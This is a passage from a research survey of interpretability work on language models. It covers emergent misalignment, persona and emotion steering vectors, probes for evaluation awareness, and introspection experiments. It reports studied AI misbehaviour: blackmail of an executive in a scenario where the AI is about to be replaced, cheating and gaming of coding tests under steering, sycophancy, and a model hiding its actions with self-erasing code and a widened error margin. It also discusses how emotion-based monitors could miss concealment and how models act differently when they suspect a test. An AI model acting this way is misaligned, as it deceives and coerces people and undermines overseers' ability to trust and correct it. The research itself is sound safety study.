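Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these measurements on GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the same approach to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They changed the method by comparing each model trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. This cancels out features that rise only because of the subject of the training, such as medicine.

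Fine-tuning on harmful advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. In all four models, it strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. The team then steered the models trained on good advice. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, far more than the harmful training had. Like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, it made the model sound like a cynical villain, though the model's answers sometimes included a note that the cruel plans were hypothetical.

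Only about a fifth of the candidate features caused misalignment, and a feature's rise during fine-tuning did not predict how well it would work for steering. Choosing features by their meaning still helped. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the selected features produced average misalignment rates of 2.2 to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for random features that had also shifted during fine-tuning. Three of the four effective features in Llama had already appeared in a 2025 study by Arditi and Chen. This overlap is weaker confirmation than an independent replication would be, because Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAE for that model, so both groups were choosing from the same dictionary.

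Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction for misalignment in open-weight models without using an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's group calculated a difference-of-means vector from a misaligned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them better behaved. The group also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment. Removing one model's vector from another can only work if the two use nearly the same coordinates, as fine-tuned versions of the same original model usually do. The result therefore suggests that different bad training sets change a model in a similar way, but it doesn't show that models from different companies share a direction.

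Fine-tuned versions of one model may also share some of the components that produce this direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they calculated a misalignment direction and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one pushed activations along it. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the lists were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be below one in a thousand.

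The two researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table shows how many answers were misaligned.

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
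| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, so the drop isn't a sign of general damage. But the test used only nine prompts, and the copies had the same starting point. The medical model had also written the good and bad answers that defined all three directions, which may have made the lists more alike. Still, the experiment shows that these heads help to cause the behaviour, at least in this model.

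According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Anthropic's researchers found evidence in their persona vectors work (2025) that models adopt misaligned personas during fine-tuning, and they found vectors that can reduce the effect. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have found directions for traits such as sycophancy and evilness, and that a difference of means is a standard way to find them. Persona vectors are closer to the method of Soligo and colleagues than to OpenAI's, because the researcher names the trait in advance. OpenAI's team started from a list of features without knowing which characters it would contain.

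### The assistant as one character among many

All these accounts assume that a model has a stock of characters before fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in their work on the Assistant Axis, a scale for how close a model is to its usual assistant character. Sofroniew and colleagues summarise that work as showing that the default assistant combines character types the model learned during pretraining. Post-training would then move the model to one region of an existing space of personas instead of building a new character.

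Emergent misalignment would be a move out of that region. The results from Bonn fit this picture. Features for the assistant's identity weakened in all four models, and strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed, including one for the assistant's role in Llama, made misaligned models behave better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how well aligned a model's answers to test questions would be after fine-tuning from its activations on those questions before fine-tuning. This is another reason to think that much of the structure is there before fine-tuning.

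It is less clear where in ordinary text the malicious characters come from. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Wang and colleagues similarly found that training on faulty answers written by people made GPT-4o misaligned only when the model's own answers had also become somewhat incoherent. So a model may represent villains from fiction without behaving like them. It seems to matter whether the training text shows an assistant behaving like the villain, or whether a language model wrote it.

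The groups agree that a few directions can strongly control a model's character. Researchers have traced refusals of harmful requests to similar directions. Similar texts activate GPT-4o's toxic persona and Gemma's harmful jailbreak persona, and the two cause similar behaviour, but the vectors themselves lie in different spaces. To compare them, researchers would have to fit a map between the models, as Zhou and colleagues did for models trained on different languages.

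Wang and colleagues' ten features are more similar to one another than random features are, but they are distinct directions. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features each produced a different kind of bad answer to the same prompt: a declaration of world domination, a lecture on how men and women must behave, and a call for mass mobilisation. Misalignment rates aren't directly comparable across studies because each team drew the line between acceptable and misaligned answers differently.

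### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that continues a story has to keep track of its characters' emotions as well as their traits. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 171 words such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word or its synonyms. The team averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, and then over all the stories for that emotion. They then subtracted the average for all emotions. To reduce noise, they also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues.

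The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. The prompts differed only in the dose, either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

The vectors are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. Fear lies close to anxiety, and joy close to excitement. The direction along which the vectors vary most runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounts for 26% of the variance. The next accounts for 15% and is related to intensity. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, these two directions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 and 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues attach little importance to this arrangement because they expect that a simple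 model of word meanings would show a similar one.

The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, not a lasting mood. When a prompt mentions an anxious friend and then a calm one, the vector for each friend's emotion becomes active again whenever the text returns to that friend. Claude uses one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other person's. Both sets work the same way for the user, the assistant and invented characters. The team also trained a probe to find emotions that a character feels but isn't expressing. The probe did well on text like its training data, but on ordinary documents it mostly picked out passages with little emotional content.

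#### Steering with emotions

To test whether emotion vectors influence choices, the team had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity's description raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. This is somewhat like adding flattering or hostile words to the description, so it shows that an emotion attached to an option affects Claude's choice, but not that Claude chooses differently in a good mood.

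The more important tests concern harmful behaviour. In one, Claude played an AI system called Alex at a fictional company. Alex learned from emails that another system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished one recognised the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. In another test, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It could admit failure or cheat with a shortcut that works only for regular sequences like those used to check the function.

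The team added or subtracted emotion vectors at 5% of the typical size of an activation. This was enough to change the outcome completely:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. This suggests that steering did not merely disrupt Claude's judgement, because disruption would probably have had similar effects in both directions.

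When researchers steered Claude towards "desperate", it cheated in calm, orderly prose, so a person reading only the transcript could miss the emotion's influence. The influence was easier to see when they steered it away from "calm", because it wrote in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

Whether an emotion is pleasant doesn't determine its effect. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less likely. Moderate anger made it more likely, but with extreme anger Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Making Claude less nervous also led to more blackmail, apparently because it had fewer moral reservations. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude agree too readily with users' false beliefs, while weakening them made it harsh. For example, with the "loving" vector added, Claude encouraged a user who believed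 that their paintings predicted disasters.

### Emotions in open-weight models

Several groups have found emotion directions in models that Anthropic did not build. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They gave the models neutral sentences and versions that a language model had rewritten to express an emotion, then looked for the directions along which the activations varied most. To check whether these directions were specific to artificial sentences, they compared them with activations for human writing in English and five other languages, including Reddit comments, Hindi stories and eighteenth-century German plays.

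On average across the layers, each emotion's direction in the human writing was close to its direction in the artificial sentences. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the model. Reichman and colleagues conclude that the emotional space is universal, but their other measurements suggest that its detailed arrangement often differs between kinds of text, even though the general directions seem to stay similar. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo, between 34% and 78% of layers had very high distortion on every dataset, meaning that the distances between texts were poorly preserved. Probes for emotions in a set of English and Spanish tweets were about 50% accurate on the base version of Llama but only 11% on the other four models.

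"Universal" here refers to languages and kinds of writing within one model. The comparison doesn't test whether Llama's directions match OLMo's. The similarity measurements also don't show that emotions affect what these models do, although Reichman and colleagues could change which emotion a model detected in a text. Wu and colleagues, whom Sofroniew and colleagues cite, report the closest match to Anthropic's result on geometry. Using a third method, SAEs, they also found an emotion space organised by pleasantness and intensity, and it predicted people's ratings of emotional words in several languages.

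### What training on human text would explain anyway

A sceptic could say that these findings are unremarkable. People often write about emotions and characters, so any network that predicts human text well has to encode them. On this view, separate labs get similar results because their models learned from similar text, and an emotion vector is no more significant than a vector for an everyday object.

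This explains why the vectors exist, why their arrangement is human-like, and why they apply to any character. It also fits the comparison between Sonnet 4.5 and its base version, the model before post-training. The two versions' emotion readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training mostly changed how active the emotions were just before the assistant's reply, increasing "brooding" and "gloomy" and decreasing "playful" and "spiteful". Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the vectors probably come from pretraining. They add that finding an emotion vector is not the interesting part, since their method would also find vectors for hunger or physical soreness.

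The deflationary reading explains the steering results less well. A network could represent desperation in order to predict novels and still keep it out of decisions about blackmail, just as small networks that process brackets can store the nesting depth without relying on it. But in Claude, steering with the vector for desperate characters in stories changed what the assistant did. Knowing that a model has learned about villains also doesn't tell us that training it on insecure code will make it act like one, which is presumably why the experts were surprised. One can extend the reading to cover these cases by adding that the assistant is itself a character the model writes, but that is a substantive claim about how the model works, and the steering experiments are the evidence for it.

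These experiments support the claims that Claude represents emotions and that these representations influence its behaviour, which is what Sofroniew and colleagues mean by "functional emotions". They don't test whether Claude feels anything, a question the team explicitly leaves aside. Claude's feelings can't be inferred from the vectors, because the same vectors are active for the emotions of users and of people in stories. The high "terrified" reading during the message about Tylenol reflects the danger of the situation, though nobody in the passage expresses fear. The team also found no sign of an emotional state that persists through a conversation, although one could exist in a form their probes can't detect.

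### Whether monitoring emotions would catch dangerous behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using the vectors as an alarm. If activation of the desperation vector rises sharply while a model is working, the system could call in a person or check the output more carefully. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether this would work. She argues that the vectors may instead represent the type of situation the model is in: how few options it has left, whether anyone is watching, and whether its actions can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperate people would also represent having no good options left. In her view, steering with it would change the model's behaviour, but only as a stand-in for the representation that drives that behaviour.

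Peiris's evidence comes from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. When the model failed repeatedly at a task, the "desperate" vector rose, then fell once the model found a way to cheat. In another set of tests, pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely and unpleasant ones made them less likely. A persona vector for perfectionism had the same restraining effect as the emotion vector for paranoia. Perfectionism isn't an emotion, but Peiris thinks the shared effect makes sense if both vectors put the model in a situation that calls for caution.

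Peiris sees a conflict between the finding that desperation leads to cheating and the finding that unpleasant emotions prevent destruction. These are compatible if each emotion has its own effect, as the blackmail experiments suggest. She also finds it odd that "satisfied" rises when the model presents an incorrect proof, but people are often satisfied with incorrect proofs. At one point she writes that steering towards desperation changed the tone of Claude's output but not its behaviour, when the experiment found the reverse. She objects that one can rescue the emotional account by assigning a different emotion to each case, but one can also rescue her own account by describing a suitable situation for any result.

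Her point about the method is stronger. The team built every vector from stories about emotions, so emotion probes can't detect anything orthogonal to all 171 of them. They may therefore miss some of the most worrying behaviour. In two episodes, Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, once with self-erasing code and once by widening a margin of error to make a result look less suspicious. Anthropic reported SAE features for concealment and strategic manipulation in these episodes, but no emotion readings.

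Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the same transcripts, which Anthropic could do with its existing tools. If the readings stay flat while the concealment features are active, an alarm based on emotions would miss this behaviour. If they rise together, the alarm would be useful here, though the cause could still be a situation that merely resembles an emotional one. To test for that, she suggests checking whether the cheating features or the rise in desperation comes first when the model fails at a task. If the cheating features are active before or at the same time as desperation, she would take desperation to be a by-product of the situation. But desperation could still make the model more likely to take a shortcut it had already noticed, so timing alone isn't enough to tell. A better test would be to steer desperation while holding the cheating features fixed, and see whether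 the rate of cheating still changes.

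## Representations of being tested and of the model's own internal state

The finished version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised the blackmail scenario as a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters because a safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the models o3 and o4-mini often wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test. The models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed these remarks and less often when they added them. A model may also recognise a test without writing so, which a transcript can't show, so researchers look for signs of recognition in the model's activations.

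Many groups can find a signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they disagree about what it represents. Researchers have also studied introspection, meaning whether a model can notice and report a change in its own activations. Anthropic's main result on introspection is easier to interpret, but other groups have mostly reproduced it in weaker forms, and one attempt found no evidence of it.

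### Unspoken recognition of tests in Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs, which describe activations in English, to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested without saying so. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned a test, but the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

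The team then ran seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. From each transcript, they took 50 random tokens of the model's response, generated an explanation for each token, and had an automatic grader check whether the explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one explanation did. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in its writing. It did so in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail scenario.

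The measure is very sensitive to grading errors because a transcript counts as aware if just one of its 50 explanations is positive. The grader agreed with two of the authors on 97% of 186 explanations. If the other 3% were all false alarms, and every explanation were equally likely to be one, then 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of ordinary transcripts would count as aware. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This result is much better evidence for the measure than the 97% agreement.

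In the blackmail scenario, the measure showed less awareness of being tested than Opus's written remarks did. Those remarks made up a small part of a long response, so a random sample could easily miss them. But even the explanations for tokens right next to a remark didn't mention a test, which is harder to explain. The team recommends using the measure only to compare evaluations, since a score of 20% doesn't mean that Opus assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

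*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the NLA results with a simpler score, which measures how strongly the J-lens favours "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. NLAs flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness. In comparisons with 594 unflagged positions, the flagged position had the higher J-lens score 85% of the time. That is reasonable agreement between two very different methods, but the score alone would detect such positions poorly. A threshold that wrongly selected only 5% of the unflagged positions would still produce about 4,700 false positives.

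The researchers also repeated three of the NLA team's checks:

| Check on Opus 4.6 | NLA measure | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards or away from awareness, on six evaluations | Rose and fell as expected on all six | Rose and fell as expected on all six |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic, on eleven evaluations | Equal or lower on all eleven, with several differences within the noise | Lower on all eleven, clearly so on eight |
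| Comparing 16 evaluations with real use | Above 5% on 10 evaluations, against 4% for Claude Code | Higher than Claude Code on 12 and higher than ordinary chats on 10 |

These checks show that both measures respond to something related to testing, but none of them separates a belief about being tested from sensitivity to test-like wording. For example, one rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. This made the prompt more believable, but it also changed its layout and tone. The steering vector came from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so it may partly represent talk about tests.

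An ablation provides better evidence that such representations affect behaviour. As Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens. The researchers removed the directions for a set of words like these and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which Sonnet said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

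The drop in stated awareness is expected from how the J-lens is built. The blackmail is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee it. But it doesn't prove that losing a belief about the test caused it, because the ablation may have made it harder for Sonnet to think about falsehood or fiction in general. In the other 93% of runs, Sonnet did not attempt blackmail, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation, so recognising the test was only one of the reasons it behaved well.

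### Test-like wording and beliefs about tests

Other groups have mostly used linear probes to look for evaluation awareness in open-weight models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports one of the first such studies, on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers built difference-of-means probes to separate testing from deployment contexts, one for each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers. For each dataset, they kept the probe that performed best on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark with labels for testing and deployment. For comparison, they tried random directions and simple classifiers that used only a prompt's length or its special tokens.

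*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies that study's prompts and difference-of-means method to other models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) similarly covers 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. It uses "evaluation awareness" only to mean information that distinguishes the two kinds of context in its set-up. This restriction is sensible because a probe alone can't show more than that.

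The main difficulty is that test prompts also look different from ordinary ones. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), citing the Llama 3.3 study, says they tend to be longer and more structured. If most test prompts in a probe's training data are multiple-choice questions and most deployment prompts are casual requests, the probe can score well by detecting multiple-choice questions. This would work in any model that represents the layout of a text, which is presumably all of them, so replicating the result on more models doesn't remove the problem.

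One solution is to vary format and purpose separately. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), researchers rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B. A standard probe classed 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the rigid layout, not to formality. The researchers then trained a probe on paired prompts designed to separate format from purpose. It misclassified only 7.2% of the ordinary requests in benchmark format and recognised every evaluation prompt written in a casual style.

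Llama's activations therefore contain some information about a prompt's purpose beyond its layout. It is less clear whether this amounts to awareness of being tested. Neither probe classed prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for safety testing, as evaluations. But a bare harmful request can look exactly like one from a malicious user, so a model could reasonably fail to recognise it as a test.

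*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment, so a probe has little chance to learn the layout. However, some of the evaluation prompts explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the resulting direction could represent the mention of a test. A model can represent that a test is mentioned without representing that it is being tested, for example when a teacher asks for help with an exam.

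Different probes can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), rewriting SAD prompts pushed Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy at telling evaluation from deployment below chance. A logistic regression probe fitted on the original prompts still separated the two classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but a difference-of-means probe stayed near chance. The logistic regression result implies that the model keeps information it fails to use in its answer, whereas from the difference-of-means result alone, that information would seem to be missing. Most of the other groups used difference-of-means probes.

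The study's argument that the better probe hadn't just memorised the prompts is weak. It rests on the simpler probe's failure, but logistic regression can fit the details of individual prompts much more closely than a difference between two averages can. Memorised content would also still help with a rewritten prompt that keeps the content of the original. A stronger test would use rewritten prompts whose originals the probe had never seen.

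In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along a direction from deployment to evaluation changed the results on three separate tasks, while random vectors of the same size had none of these effects. Accuracy on general tasks fell only modestly. As in the Sonnet 4.5 ablation, changing such a representation changed the model's behaviour. But a direction that represents only test-like wording could have the same effect if training has taught the model to respond to exam questions in a particular way.

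The confound can also affect attempts to make tests more realistic. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes seven deployment-style versions of each test prompt, and a probe selects the one that looks most like ordinary use. If the probe mostly detects layout, it will select for casual layout, and the model may still recognise the situation as artificial. To isolate a belief about testing, researchers could keep the wording almost identical and change one fact, such as the date of an email, so that the situation becomes impossible, since a probe for layout shouldn't respond to that change.

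### Injected thoughts in Claude

Recognising a test requires a model to make inferences about its surroundings, while introspection, in the limited sense of these experiments, means accurately reporting something about its own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested introspection by adding a known concept to Claude's activations and checking whether the model detected it.

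Lindsey used a "Tell me about" prompt to make a vector for each word, a method that Anthropic's researchers reused when they tested the J-space. He then told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added a word's vector to the activations from just before this question until the end of the answer.

A language model graded the answers. To succeed, Claude had to give a coherent answer, say that it noticed a thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned the concept could infer the thought from its own text. In one failed trial, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

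Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Claude usually did not detect injections that were too weak, while concepts injected too strongly dominated the answer, as when Claude responded to "dust" by describing a speck of dust. Sometimes the concept affected the answer without Claude reporting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

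Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. The injections didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with no, which is evidence against a general bias toward yes. To test whether Claude says yes only to get an opportunity to talk about the injected concept, he changed the prompt so that it would discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate on Opus 4.1 was still 18%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites the argument that detection is the most convincing part of the result because a vector for a word like "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so its content can't explain why Claude says yes.

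The effect depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

In another experiment, he injected an unrelated word while Claude read a sentence. Claude could often name the word as its thought and still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't simply made it misread the text. He also inserted words such as "bread" into Claude's reply where they made no sense. Claude normally called the inserted word an accident, but was more likely to accept it as intended if he had injected the matching concept beforehand. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the effect on injected thoughts, which suggests that Claude has at least two separate mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect.

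Under Lindsey's definition, a model's report of its internal state must be accurate, depend on that state, not rely on the model reading its own output, and come from a representation of the state itself. The last condition is meant to distinguish "I am having a thought about love" from a mere impulse to say "love". Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition, and he doesn't claim to have shown everything the definition requires.

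### Replications with stricter and looser scores

An independent researcher applied Lindsey's four scoring criteria to Llama 3.1 405B and found no successes in 400 trials and no false positives in 80 control trials. Llama wrote normal text that didn't mention the concept when injections were weak, and named the concept but wrote nonsense when they were strong. It didn't seem to have the range of strengths in between at which Opus can name the concept and still write coherently.

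The 400 trials covered five strengths, with 80 trials at each. If Llama had matched Opus's 20% success rate at just one strength, and the trials were independent, the chance of it failing all 80 trials at that strength would be below one in ten million. But the researcher tested only two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters, while Opus's 20% is an average over 50 words. In the extreme case where a fifth of concepts always work and the rest never do, two random concepts would both fail 64% of the time. The researcher also used a compressed version of Llama with less precise numbers, which may have made it more fragile. The result is good evidence that large post-trained models don't all share the ability in this form, but weaker evidence that Llama lacks it entirely.

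*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a positive but weaker result on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected the concept only while Qwen processed the first turn of the conversation and stopped before it answered, so any effect on the answer had to come from what Qwen had stored at the earlier positions. They measured the probabilities of possible answers instead of counting the answers Qwen gave. If an injection raises the probability of "yes" from 1% to 5%, for example, almost nothing would register under Lindsey's criteria because Qwen would still nearly always say no. The signal depended on the prompt and weakened in the last layers. It also appeared in two larger models.

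The score in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) is looser in another way. The researchers wrote the start of the answer themselves, stating that the model had detected a thought about a certain word, and checked whether it would name the injected word next. Mamba-3, a recurrent model, did so for 49 of 101 words, and Nemotron for 93 of 99. These rates are much higher than Claude's 20%, but the task was easier because the models didn't have to decide whether there was an injection. The researchers say that these results don't establish spontaneous detection.

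These results are compatible. Qwen's answer probabilities can shift without changing its answer, and a model can name a concept when told that one is present without noticing it unprompted. The results are confusing only if described as replications of the same finding. No open-weight result here matches Lindsey's, in which Claude first said yes and then named the concept.

Detecting an injection and identifying it may be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment extensively on open models and examined what the models said when they guessed wrong. It added controls for a tendency to say yes, both in general and in this particular set-up. The results were very sensitive to the prompt, but some evidence of introspection remained. Such controls are hard enough to interpret that the researchers revised their own reading of one of them.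 *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes evidence that models can notice an anomaly but often make up what it was.

When Lindsey injected the negative of a concept vector into Claude Opus at a suitable strength, the model detected it about as often as the original vector, but the words it named followed no clear pattern. Random vectors had to be much larger to be detected, and even then Claude reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. Detection evidently doesn't require a vector with a nameable meaning, though Claude is more sensitive to some directions than to others.

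### Why the results differ

Post-training is one possible cause of the difference between Claude and Llama. Lindsey found that Claude's base models often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, and none had a detection rate above its false-positive rate. The researcher who tested Llama suspects that Anthropic's way of training the assistant character matters. This is plausible, but Llama 3.1 405B has also been through post-training, and it differs from Opus in its training data, its architecture and probably its size. To test the idea, someone would have to train the same base model in several ways and run the experiment on each version.

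Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models Lindsey tested and the best at this task, but performance didn't strongly follow capability among the other Claude models. The signal in Qwen, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1, shows that a model doesn't need to be very large to be sensitive to injections.

Damage from the injection is a more serious concern. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises two criticisms: injections can push a model towards saying yes, and models can't reliably distinguish a change in their activations from a change in their input. Lindsey's results on unrelated questions are good evidence against a general yes bias in Opus 4.1, but they may not hold for other models. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the model answers 1 for no injection and 2 for an injection, which at least avoids the word "yes". *Open-Weight Masked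 Introspection* proposes comparing an injection with another disturbance that affects the model equally strongly. If the model reports both equally often, it is probably detecting disruption rather than a particular thought.

Research on the mechanism supports part of this criticism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* identifies "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers that respond to injections and suppress later "gate" features, which produce the default answer, "no." According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), gate features are most active when there is no injection, and their activity falls whether researchers inject a concept or its negative.

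A very simple version of such a gate would be

g = max(0, 1 − |x|)

where x is how far the activation has moved from its normal value along some direction. The gate is fully active at x = 0 and silent at both x = 1 and x = −1, so it can signal that something has changed but not what. This would explain why negative vectors worked on Opus and why models often detect a concept that they can't name. It might also explain why the signal fades in Qwen's last layers, if gates there keep the answer at no. The authors of *Latent Introspection* consider this plausible but haven't tested it.

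*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines attention heads instead of features and identifies a small circuit that recurs in three model families. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar success rates would be, because the researchers could intervene on the circuit's parts to test how one controls another. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* describes heads with a similar gating pattern in a different introspection task.

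Whether a mechanism like this counts as introspection depends partly on how introspection is defined. According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Singh and colleagues (2026) regard the results as consistent with generic anomaly detection and ask for evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own state. The study argues in response that detecting an internal change is introspective if the report depends on the change, uses an internal route and doesn't simply translate the change into an answer. But both sides should be able to agree that it is an empirical question whether a model can tell that a concept came from inside the model and not from its input.

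*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injects concepts into a model that processes both images and text. When the model saw a plain grey image, it correctly reported the injected concept as a thought in 34.7% of trials. A real photograph suppressed these reports. Replacing the photograph's activations with those of the grey image from layer 15 onwards brought the rate back to 33.3%. When the replacement began at layer 25 or later, the rate stayed below 3%, and in 69% to 77% of trials the model said that it could see the injected concept in the picture. The model therefore reported the same kind of injection as a thought or as something it saw, depending on what it had already read from the image. At least in this model, the report of where a concept came from seems to be an inference from context, which can be wrong even when the model has detected the concept.

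## Whether representations become more orderly as models grow

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's introspection tests, also performed best. Such results may suggest that models become more structured inside as they grow, but "more structured" can refer to four changes, and a model could undergo one without the others. Single units such as neurons may become easier to interpret. The concepts a model represents may become more abstract. The model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Different models may also become more alike, a trend that Huh and colleagues reported and Gröger and colleagues partly attributed to biases in the measurement.

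### Goodfire's neuron audit

A neuron is a number that an MLP computes from the residual stream. The MLP multiplies a fixed direction by that number and adds the result back to the stream. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most neurons make sense on their own, so researchers can study a network without first training an SAE to untangle it. He describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

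From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. (A neuron in this kind of model can take positive or negative values, and each sign counts as a pole.) About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2 to 4%. Earlier figures were much lower. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

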